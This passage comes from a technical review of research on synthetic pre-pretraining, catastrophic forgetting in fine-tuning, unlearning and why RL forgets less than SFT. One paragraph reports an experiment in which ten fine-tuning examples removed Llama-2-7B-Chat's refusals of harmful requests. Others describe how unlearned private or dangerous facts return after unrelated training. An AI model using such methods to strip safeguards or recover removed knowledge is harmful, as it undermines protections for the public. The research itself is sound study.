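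Extra artificial data also takes extra computation. Stern and colleagues held total computation fixed and gave 1% to 10% of it to pre-pretraining. This never produced a lower loss on ordinary text than training only on text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, repeating them worked better than adding artificial data. The longest run trained a model with 881 million weights on 50 billion tokens, and neither Shuffle-Dyck nor the cellular automata improved its loss or its average benchmark score.

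They also measured forgetting. The models' loss on the artificial data began to rise as soon as they switched to ordinary text. Making the same artificial data 5% of every batch prevented this but did not reliably help with ordinary text. Stern and colleagues take the forgetting as a sign that later training overwrites the priors. Models trained on computer code in the first stage also forgot it, even though most of the tokens in code also appear in ordinary text. This suggests that the forgetting was more than models ceasing to assign probability to brackets that no longer appeared.

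The experiment didn't include a relearning test, so it can't distinguish erasure from suppression. Hu and colleagues' pruning result shows that attention heads from the bracket stage can remain important for predicting English, whether or not the model is still good with brackets.

### Longer training and richer artificial data

The main evidence for a long-lasting gain comes from larger models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) first trained models with up to 7 billion weights on Shuffle-Dyck for 500 steps, about 1 billion tokens. After a further 100 billion tokens from each of two text collections, the pre-pretrained models with 3 billion weights led ordinary ones by 1.6 and 1.2 points on an average of ten benchmarks. On one collection, the pre-pretrained model scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while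 the ordinary model scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The pre-pretrained 7-billion-weight model led by 1.0 point after 75.5 billion tokens.

The extra computation, about 1% of the total, is too small to explain a saving of 21 billion tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues also trained control models, with up to 3 billion weights, that spent the 500 first-stage steps on ordinary text. These stayed close to the models with no first stage. But the controls restarted their optimiser and learning-rate schedule between stages, and Stern and colleagues found that such a restart makes a text control worse, which weakens the comparison.

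More seriously, Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary the scale of the random weights. Most of their results also come from single runs. Their gains did not fade over 100 billion tokens, which is hard to explain if the baseline soon learns the same thing. But better random weights might still give the baseline the same scores, as they did in the smaller models.

Yamaguchi and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the idea that training on brackets teaches models grammar. Shuffle-Dyck gave a stable improvement on a grammar test in only one of 12 combinations of model size and text collection. It made models better at repeating a list from earlier in the text in all 12, though the improvement was stable in only seven. They conclude that pre-pretraining helps with long-range retrieval. An induction circuit does something similar, but Fittschen and colleagues found that Shuffle-Dyck did not produce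 early induction heads in their smaller models, so the mechanism may be different.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on data from simple programs that sort a list, remove duplicates or merge two lists. After a few million tokens of this data, small models reached the baseline's loss with 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics that the baseline needed. Gains also appeared in models with up to 1.3 billion weights, and they persisted after fine-tuning on further tasks. This is one of the few direct tests of whether an advantage from pre-pretraining survives both pretraining and fine-tuning.

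The task of removing duplicates helped in Jiang and colleagues' experiments but lowered the scores of Yamaguchi and colleagues' models by 7.2 points on average. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the task fails because it only requires tracking which tokens have appeared, not retrieving a specific earlier position. The amount of data may also matter, since their first stage used hundreds of times more than the few million tokens that worked for Jiang and colleagues.

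Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the first stage helps only by leaving weights of a convenient size. They shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps the sizes but destroys the structure, and performance on small algorithmic tasks fell sharply. The answer is less clear for language. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had earlier found, in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, that shuffled weights kept part of the benefit for language modelling. This fits with Stern and colleagues' finding that the scale of the random weights matters.

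The earlier experiment also showed that some inherited weights can reduce the benefit of others. Shinnick and colleagues first trained a small transformer to copy sequences, then trained it to retrieve a stored value. Retrieval accuracy was 18.8% when they kept all the weights from the first stage, and 99.0% when they kept only the attention layers and started the rest from random weights.

Formal logic gave the largest late advantage. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens of step-by-step logical proofs, then on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. It reached 80% average accuracy on 17 language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens than the baseline. At the end of training it scored 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for the baseline and 80.3% for a model that had started on bracket languages.

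Almost none of this showed in perplexity, which was 11.07 after training on either logic or brackets and 11.18 for the baseline, a difference of 1%. The logic model's internal activations also varied along fewer directions than the baseline's throughout training, so the first stage changed the model in a way that barely affected the loss.

However, the size of the accuracy gain is uncertain. Each figure comes from one run, and Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one pre-pretrained model reached 80%. That choice could favour pre-pretraining, because it excludes any task that only the baseline learned. They also did not test whether the gain lasts through SFT.

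### A noise prior in robotics

*The Gaussian Is Enough* (Xu, Shah and colleagues, September 2026) found that different priors made little difference after fine-tuning in an experiment on robot controllers, called policies, that use flow matching. Such a policy starts from a random sample and gradually transforms it into a sequence of movements. "Prior" here means the distribution that supplies the sample, usually a Gaussian, rather than the policy's starting weights.

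In training, the computer draws a sample $a_0$ from this distribution and takes a correct action $a_1$ from a human demonstration. It then picks a point between them,

$$a_t=(1-t)a_0+ta_1$$

and the network learns to output the direction of travel, $a_1-a_0$. If a movement had one number, with a sample of −1 and a target of 2, the halfway point would be 0.5 and the correct output 3. A sample of 1.5 would leave a distance of only 0.5. A distribution closer to the correct actions might therefore make the task easier.

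Xu and colleagues replaced the Gaussian with rough actions from an already trained policy, which were about three times closer to the correct actions. When they trained a policy from random weights, this raised success on five simulated kitchen tasks from about 18% to 28%. When they fine-tuned a pretrained policy instead, none of the six alternatives they tried was significantly better than the Gaussian.

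The result was similar across eight simulated tasks when the policies had at least a quarter of the demonstrations. With only 5%, or about 10 to 20 demonstrations per task, one alternative succeeded 25.9% of the time, compared with 18.9% for the Gaussian. In 1,250 trials on real two-armed robots, three of the four alternatives were statistically tied with the Gaussian and the fourth did worse.

All the fine-tuned policies in each comparison started from the same pretrained weights, so the experiment can't show whether the influence of those weights disappeared. Fine-tuning with the rough actions changed the policies' internal representation of the camera images and other inputs by about 2 to 2.5 times as much as fine-tuning with Gaussian noise, yet the final movements were similar. Xu and colleagues also varied the learning rate of the part of the network that produces this representation,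 and that affected success far more than the choice of noise did.

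## What fine-tuning erases in language models

A pretrained language model holds facts and skills as well as general ways of processing sequences, and fine-tuning can damage them one at a time. Harmon and colleagues measured this damage in nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being a model before and after further training. Both models in a pair answered the same multiple-choice questions from 12 public benchmarks.

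### Counting lost answers

Besides forgotten questions, which go from right to wrong, Harmon and colleagues count gained ones, which go from wrong to right. Lucky guesses would inflate both counts, so they assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random from the $k$ options. With four options, every three wrong guesses then imply one lucky one. If accuracy is $a_1$ before training and $a_2$ after it, the share of questions that should go from right to wrong by luck is

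$$\frac{1-a_1}{k-1}(1-a_2)$$

and they subtract this from the raw count.

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning, but 120 questions have gone from right to wrong and 120 from wrong to right. By the formula, luck accounts for 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% of the questions, or 30, in each direction. That leaves 90 questions forgotten and 90 gained.

The correction may be too small. By the same assumptions, the model in this example is guessing on 400 questions. If it guessed afresh on them each time and its knowledge stayed the same, about 75 would go from right to wrong, and the formula would remove only 30 of those. Real models seem to guess more consistently. Harmon and colleagues believe that RL barely changed one of their models, INTELLECT-2, and its corrected figures were only 1.3% forgotten and 1.4% gained.

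Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, produced nearly the same result in Qwen2.5-14B as in the invented example. Overall, the model forgot 8.0% of the questions and gained 8.9%. In general knowledge it forgot 23.4% and gained 5.1%, while in mathematics it forgot 6.2% and gained 17.8%.

The table gives the range across models for each kind of training. A base model has had no post-training, and reasoning training means SFT or RL on problems with worked-out reasoning.

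| Further training | Questions forgotten | Questions gained |
|---|---:|---:|
| More pretraining on code or mathematics | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Instruction tuning | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

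A few models account for the highest figures. Without Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, the highest forgetting rate in the third row would be 9.3%. In the last row, the 28.8% comes from OpenMath2, a model specialised in mathematics, and the next highest figure is 17.7%. Larger models usually forgot less. In one family trained on a small set of reasoning examples, forgetting fell from 7.7% with 7 billion weights to 3.9% with 32 billion.

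Some questions count as forgotten because the model didn't follow the format. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct often ignored the instructions and sometimes produced random text in several languages. Models trained on code sometimes put the answer inside a program, and they appeared to forget far more when the prompt contained no worked examples.

Losses can be much larger when fine-tuning covers only one kind of task. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of a 1-billion-weight model, each time on 6,000 examples of a single task. Fine-tuning on classification, where the answer is a short label, lowered scores on writing tasks such as summarising by an average of 61.4%. Fine-tuning on writing tasks changed classification scores by 0.3%, which was not significant.

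Part of this asymmetry comes from how the models were tested. The original models were only guessing on the classification tasks, so they had no ability to lose. Sun and Dredze also read the classification answers from the label probabilities, so a model could not fail by writing something other than a label.

### Output embeddings of absent tokens

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) looked for the weights responsible for forgetting. They trained six models, with up to 1.4 billion weights, on 40 million tokens of Korean text and measured how much the loss rose on English and computer code. They then repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at its pretrained values. If freezing a group reduces forgetting, changes to that group must have contributed to the forgetting.

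The groups of weights differed in location and typical gradient size. One location was the output embeddings, which the output layer uses to compute each token's score. In five of the six models, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31% to 51%, and the models learned Korean at least as well as without freezing. These were most of the output weights, and they belonged largely to tokens that were rare or absent in the Korean text. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the model reduced forgetting by 0.4% to 12%, and freezing that many input weights reduced it by less than 3%. One of the five models uses the same embeddings for input and output, so their effects can't be separated in that model. The sixth and smallest model broke down during training at the learning rate chosen for it.

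Body weights also contribute a great deal to forgetting. Freezing those with the largest gradients removed 26% to 57% of the forgetting, but it also reduced what the models learned about Korean by 1% to 41%. Developers can protect the output embeddings, by contrast, with almost no loss in performance on the new task.

It may seem odd that a token can be affected by text in which it never appears. Take the English token "Tuesday" and a Korean text that doesn't contain it. At each position, the body of the model summarises the context as a list of numbers, $h$. The output layer multiplies $h$ by each token's output embedding $w_t$ to get a score, then converts all the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Raising the probability of the correct next token therefore requires lowering the others. The gradient for one token's output embedding is

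$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t}=(p_t-y_t)\,h$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to that token, and $y_t$ is 1 if the token came next and 0 otherwise.

For "Tuesday", $y_t$ is always 0, so every position in the Korean text pushes its embedding a little in the direction $-h$, which lowers its score. The changes add up because the values of $h$ at different positions have much in common and no position pushes the other way. On English text, the model then gives "Tuesday" too low a probability, and the loss rises.

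Plain gradient descent would barely change the weights, because $p_t$ is tiny. Adam changes them much more, because it divides the average gradient $m$ by $\sqrt v+\epsilon$. If one weight's gradient stays close to $5\times10^{-8}$, both $m$ and $\sqrt v$ are about that size. With the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, each step is then 83% of the full learning rate. A weight with a steady gradient 10,000 times larger would move only slightly faster.

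Input embeddings avoid this problem because a token's input embedding receives a gradient only when the token appears in the text. In the models with separate input and output embeddings, 35% to 51% of the input weights never received a gradient during the Korean training, while every output weight did.

This explanation suggests that raising $\epsilon$ for the output layer alone would reduce forgetting. Han and colleagues raised it to 0.0001, which cuts the step in the example from 83% of the learning rate to 0.05%. The change removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven stable configurations, with models from 410 million to 12 billion weights. Averaged over two or three runs, the models also learned Korean slightly better. That benefit is less certain for the 410-million-weight model, which learned 7% less with the change over six runs, with results that varied widely from run to run.

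Han and colleagues could not repair the damage after training. The embeddings of absent tokens had moved mostly in one shared direction, but subtracting that movement recovered less than 5% of the loss. They found that the remaining changes to those embeddings had come to compensate for the shared movement, and subtracting only the shared movement left those compensating changes in place.

Where forgetting occurs in a model also depends on the new data. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Korean instructions, raising $\epsilon$ removed 30% to 43% of the forgetting. On English instructions, which use familiar tokens, it removed only 6% to 15%. Freezing the MLP layers, the parts of the body that process each position separately, removed 28% to 45% of the forgetting on English instructions but reduced learning by 4% to 15%. Output embeddings therefore probably explain little of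 the forgetting in ordinary English post-training.

### Lack of capacity and the optimiser's path

A model may forget because its weights can't hold both the old and new knowledge, or because the optimiser takes a path that loses the old knowledge even though there is room for both. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by adding a penalty to the fine-tuning loss. The penalty is the KL divergence between the original model's predictions on old text and the current model's. If the model can learn the new data while the penalty holds its old predictions in place, it had enough capacity for both.

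In the first experiment, a transformer with 2 million weights was trained on four tasks in succession: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time a new one began. Mixing in examples of the earlier tasks, generated by the model itself, preserved its ability to do all four. The network was therefore large enough for all the tasks, and the forgetting came from the path the optimiser took during ordinary training.

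Capacity did limit other small models. Marek and colleagues pretrained two models with 6 million weights each, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with the penalty. The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the second could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. In a wider comparison, every model reached a target loss on Spanish when the penalty was weak, but with severe forgetting. When the penalty was strong, small models and models with very long pretraining failed to reach that loss within 100 passes through the data.

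Models of the same size still forget different amounts depending on how they are fine-tuned. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned models of one size, all with the same loss on English, until they all reached the same loss on Spanish. Lower learning rates again caused less forgetting, but below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further.

Most of these models had at most 46 million weights. The one experiment with a more realistically sized model fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of general knowledge, so this model seems to have had spare capacity. Han and colleagues' result supports the same conclusion for Korean. Changing the optimiser prevented forgetting without reducing learning, so a lack of capacity can't explain the forgetting.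 Capacity may be a bigger problem for small models with very long pretraining. Some developers now train on up to 60,000 tokens per weight.

### Testing whether knowledge is erased or suppressed

None of these measurements can distinguish erasure from suppression. The relearning test on the arithmetic network retrained it on the lost facts themselves. Tests on language models often retrain the model on related material that leaves out the answers, so if the model then produces the answers, its weights probably still held them.

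*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) applies this test to models from which researchers have tried to erase 18 concepts. The extra training uses paragraphs about each concept, without direct answers to the test questions, and the paper treats any recovery as a sign of suppression. However, those paragraphs could also help a model work out an answer or make a better guess. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) uses a stricter test. It gives the same extra training to a model that never learned the facts, and counts only recovery beyond that model's score as evidence that the knowledge was still there. It tests networks that store databases of linked facts, but the same control would work for language models.

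Invented facts make the test easier to interpret, because a model can't guess them. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

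To test for suppression, Zheng and colleagues retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 100% when retraining began after those 150 steps, and 96% when it began after all the training on new people. A model can't infer one person's birthday from other people's, so almost all the facts must still have been in the weights.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern in a safety experiment. Ten training examples that gave Llama-2-7B-Chat an obedient new identity reduced its refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals restored it to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of suppression, because refusing is a single general behaviour that ten examples might teach from scratch.

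### Forgetting that reverses itself

Suppressed facts can return even without a relearning stage. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose attributes, such as hometown, came from lists that did not overlap. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose attributes all came from B's lists.

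Recall of group A's facts fell to 12%, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and later declined slowly. At the lowest point, the model had mostly stopped giving answers from A's lists, but for 86% of the facts it still ranked the person's correct answer above every other answer on A's list.

Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to the sentence patterns that all the biographies share, which give the model's internal activations for different people a large shared component. At first, the quickest way to reduce the loss is to shift this component towards B's answers, which makes those answers more likely for everyone, including the people in group A. The network also rescales its activations to a fixed length, so as the shared component grows, the part that distinguishes one person from another shrinks.

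This does no harm while the model's individual guesses about the new people are wrong. Once it has learned their facts, the large shared component interferes, and further training shrinks it. The model can then recall Group A's facts again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

An intervention supported this account. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change from the scores for group A's answers, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. When the new people's answers came from both groups' lists, forgetting was gradual, with no collapse.

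Palit and colleagues saw the same fall and recovery in recall of old facts when they fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, on invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities. When the new facts were about the manufacturers of real products, recall of the old facts kept falling. The researchers suggest that the kind of product hints at its manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training never reverses it. But the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways, and this was the only pretrained model they tested.

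Most of the old facts were still in the weights in both cases. Palit and colleagues took the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix in the body and removed its strongest single direction. This restored most of the lost recall, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. So even forgetting that continues throughout training can be mostly suppression.

Palit and colleagues' repair succeeded, whereas Han and colleagues failed to undo forgetting after training, but the experiments differed. Han and colleagues edited the output embeddings after training on millions of tokens of Korean, and measured the loss on whole texts. Palit and colleagues edited the body after training on a limited set of facts, and tested recall of particular answers.

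### Unlearned facts that return

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove chosen knowledge, such as private or dangerous information. If it only suppresses the knowledge, harmless later training may restore it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this with a version of Llama-2-7B that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. They used three unlearning methods to remove what it had learned about ten of them, then fine-tuned the model further and asked for those ten authors' full names.

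One set of further training data contained other questions about the ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained requests for full names, in the same form as the test, but only for different authors. The second set consistently restored more of the missing names. After 50 steps of one unlearning method, it restored names within a few updates, while the first set restored none even after many. Seeing a name again was not enough to restore it, since the first set's questions included the authors' names. The second set never mentioned those names, so the ones it restored must still have been in the weights.

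Yoon and colleagues conclude that sentence structure matters more than topic in whether later fine-tuning brings back facts a model was trained to forget. Training on sentences with the same structure as the forgotten ones changes the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten sentences would. Rewording the material in many different ways before unlearning it made the facts less likely to return.

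An earlier benchmark, *BLUR* (2025), instead found that unlearned knowledge returned more strongly when the new data overlapped more with it. Yoon and colleagues point out that the benchmark's datasets differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. When they allowed every dataset the same number of steps and took the best result, most of the advantage of related data disappeared. After unlearning facts about Harry Potter, even meaningless Latin filler text led to about as much recovery as passages about the books.

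The evidence from filler text is less direct than the evidence from authors' names, because its recovery score measures how much of the original model's wording reappears, and a model could score higher partly by writing normally again. But the model had learned the authors' names through fine-tuning. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the same limitation. It explains mathematically how related text can revive unlearned knowledge, but its assumptions cover only knowledge acquired in fine-tuning, not pretraining.

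## Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less than supervised fine-tuning

Most of the forgetting described so far came from training on text the model didn't write. In on-policy RL, a model trains on its own outputs, and several research groups have found that it forgets less this way. They disagree about how much of this advantage remains when SFT uses a well-chosen learning rate, and about whether it lasts through a long series of tasks.

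### What each method learns from

Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives output $y$ to prompt $x$. For a single output, the two losses are

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\log\pi(y^*\mid x),\qquad L_{\mathrm{RL}}=-A(x,y)\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

SFT raises the probability of the example answer $y^*$ however unlikely it was before, whereas RL adjusts the probability of the model's own output $y$. The advantage $A$ compares the reward for $y$ with the average reward for other outputs to the same prompt, so better-than-average outputs become more likely and worse ones less likely. GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the experiments below, estimates that average from a group of answers the model has just written.

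Suppose a question has two correct answers, a short one that the model gives 30% of the time and a long one that it gives 2% of the time. The other 68% of its answers are wrong. SFT on the long answer pushes its probability towards 100%. RL that rewards both correct answers could remove the wrong ones, which would leave the short answer at 94% and the long one at 6%. Both models would then always be right, but the KL divergence of the new model from the old one would be 3.91 after SFT and 1.14 after RL.

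SFT can cause forgetting even when every example is correct, because it trains the model to prefer some correct answers over others. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses this in a very simple classifier, where fitting the style of the examples can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers and disrupt earlier predictions. Idealised RL avoids this because nothing in its training favours one style over another.

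### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot controller, OpenVLA 7B, to pick up a can, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. They trained dozens of models with RL, without a KL penalty, and dozens with SFT, varying the settings, then compared the best combinations of new-task and old-task scores that each method achieved. As scores on the new task rose, scores on old tasks stayed nearly constant with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics.

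Shenfeld and colleagues needed hundreds of runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they used a small three-layer network that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The best predictor was the KL divergence $D(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$ between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, measured on the new task. A curve based only on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods ($R^2=0.96$). Measures of how far the weights had moved had an $R^2$ of at most 0.58. In the language models, KL divergence had an $R^2$ of 0.71.

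Shenfeld and colleagues also used the small network to test whether RL itself reduces forgetting. They calculated which correct labels would change the model least, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. So the advantage seems to come from the answers a model ends up giving, and SFT can share it when trained on suitable examples.

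RL also differs from SFT in learning from wrong answers, which might have explained why it tends to forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry task with an RL method that ignores wrong answers and an offline method that uses them. The RL method behaved like GRPO and the offline method like SFT, which suggests that the important difference is training on the model's own outputs.

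"RL's Razor" also proves that, under certain conditions, RL with rewards of 0 and 1 converges to the solution closest to the starting model, and the title refers to this preference. The proof requires the set of possible models to have a convenient geometry that neural networks generally lack. It also measures closeness by $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, while the best predictor of forgetting was the reverse divergence, $D(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$. In the small network, however, $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ predicted forgetting almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93.

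### Fresh outputs and unequal gains

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. The SFT examples were correct answers from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

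| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

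On instruction following, the models learned more from SFT than from reinforcement learning, which may account for part of the larger loss under SFT. That can't explain the loss on Countdown, where they learned less from SFT and still lost about 30 points or more.

Chen and colleagues also tested how recent the model's own outputs need to be. SFT on correct answers that the original model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting and scored about as well as ordinary SFT or better. Developers may therefore get much of the benefit without generating new answers at every step.

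A simulation by Chen and colleagues suggests that RL's advantage depends on the model already producing something close to the new behaviour. They represented a model's outputs as two bell-shaped curves, one for old knowledge and one near the new task. RL moved the second curve to the new target and left the first almost unchanged, while SFT took probability from the first. But RL also began to forget as the target moved farther away, and it forgot slightly more than SFT when the model started with only one curve.

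Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on seven tasks in sequence, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. By the end, accuracy had fallen an average of 10.4 points below each task's best level with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. The score on MMMU, a test of general knowledge with images, fell from 52.1 to 40.1 with SFT but rose to 54.2 with GRPO.

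The comparison was uneven. Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT, and the models did not learn equally well. On questions about medical images, which the original model answered with 21.8% accuracy, SFT reached 62.2% and GRPO 41.3%. Their explanation for GRPO's stability also helps explain such gaps. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the reward causes no update. The model therefore doesn't learn from a question it always gets wrong, although such a question also causes no forgetting.

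### How a KL penalty sets the strength of the prior

Many developers subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model. For one prompt, training then maximises

$$\sum_y\pi(y)r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The probabilities must add up to 1, a constraint that a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short derivation. Setting the derivative for each $\pi(y)$ to zero yields

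$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

Since $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are the same for every output, solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

This formula has the form of Bayes' rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) identifies the original model as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence. The penalty adds an explicit prior to the objective, which the starting weights alone do not, but this prior is over outputs rather than weights. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic check.

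If one output has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0, its odds relative to the others increase by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 2.72 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Probability before RL | After RL, $\beta=1$ | After RL, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 23.2% | over 99.9% |

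Two models that initially gave this output probabilities of 1% and 10% finish about 20 points apart with the strong penalty but less than half a point apart with the weak one, so under the weak penalty their different priors have almost no effect on its final probability. An output with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign exact zeros, but they can't learn from an answer they never produce during training. An answer with a probability of 1% has about a 5% chance of appearing in a group of 5 samples, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and a 47% chance in a group of 64, as in Shenfeld and colleagues'.

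Outputs with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio, however small the penalty. In the earlier example, the short correct answer stays 15 times as likely as the long one, even as $\beta$ approaches zero. A habit that doesn't affect the reward could survive in the same way, though whether real dispositions survive RL is disputed. If $\beta$ is exactly zero, the objective no longer determines the ratio, which then depends on the path that training takes.

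The formula also suggests why removing the penalty often makes little difference. Chen and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05, at which a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 485 million, so the penalty hardly restrains rewarded answers. Without the penalty, GRPO showed a similar balance of learning and forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

### KL divergence and attention heads

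Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, weaker than the one Shenfeld and colleagues found. Supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-1B gave a divergence of 61 on instruction following and 1,255 on Countdown, but performance on other tasks fell by similar amounts, 26.2 and 24.2 points. Divergences measured on different new tasks are evidently not comparable.

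A theorem in *TMS* (2026) gives a firmer guarantee for the divergence on the old tasks. The average score on old prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by at most the average of $\sqrt{2D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$ over those prompts. A divergence of 0.02 on every prompt would limit the change to 0.2. This is only an upper limit, so a model can diverge a lot on the old prompts and still answer them correctly.

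*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT with RL by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions. The RL model kept more of its old abilities, even though its outputs on the old tasks had a larger KL divergence from the original model's. This doesn't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues' finding, which concerns divergence on the new task, but it does show that KL divergence alone can't fully predict forgetting.

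Rojas Nunez and colleagues looked for a better explanation in the attention heads. They gave the model a chemistry question and replaced the outputs of some heads with those from an altered question, such as one about a different molecule. They trained a mask value between 0 and 1 for each head to find a small set whose replacement made the model give the altered question's answer. The heads with high values made up the model's circuit.

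They repeated the search after SFT and after RL. A head counts as vulnerable if its mask value is lower after SFT than after RL by more than a set margin. This measure, which they call differential circuit vulnerability, compares the damage from the two methods but doesn't show how much either did by itself.

The original circuit had 297 heads, about half of all the heads in the model. In the runs that reached high scores on the new task, the SFT model kept 63.5% of the circuit's heads after one pass through the data and 59.0% after two. The RL model kept 69.8% and then 72.5%. RL learned the new task more slowly, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because the gap was widest among models with high scores. At low scores, the two methods preserved similar shares of the circuit.

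This evidence is suggestive but has several weaknesses. The search used chemistry questions, so it identified heads that matter for the new task, which may not be the ones that support old abilities. Two unrelated sets that each contained half the heads would share about half their members by chance. Running the search twice on the unchanged model would show how much of the apparent loss comes from the search itself. The RL run began from the SFT model, so RL may have restored heads that SFT had disrupted. The experiment therefore can't show what RL alone would have done to the original model.

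### When the advantage shrinks

Part of RL's reported advantage comes from poor settings for SFT. Chen and colleagues saw SFT cause the most forgetting when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on general knowledge. Joshi and colleagues repeated this case with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, and SFT matched GRPO's score on the new task with essentially no forgetting. Chen and colleagues had found that a low rate prevented SFT from learning enough, but they compared only two rates, and they did so for SFT on the model's own earlier answers. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the settings widely and still found an advantage for RL, so the learning rate may not account for all of it.

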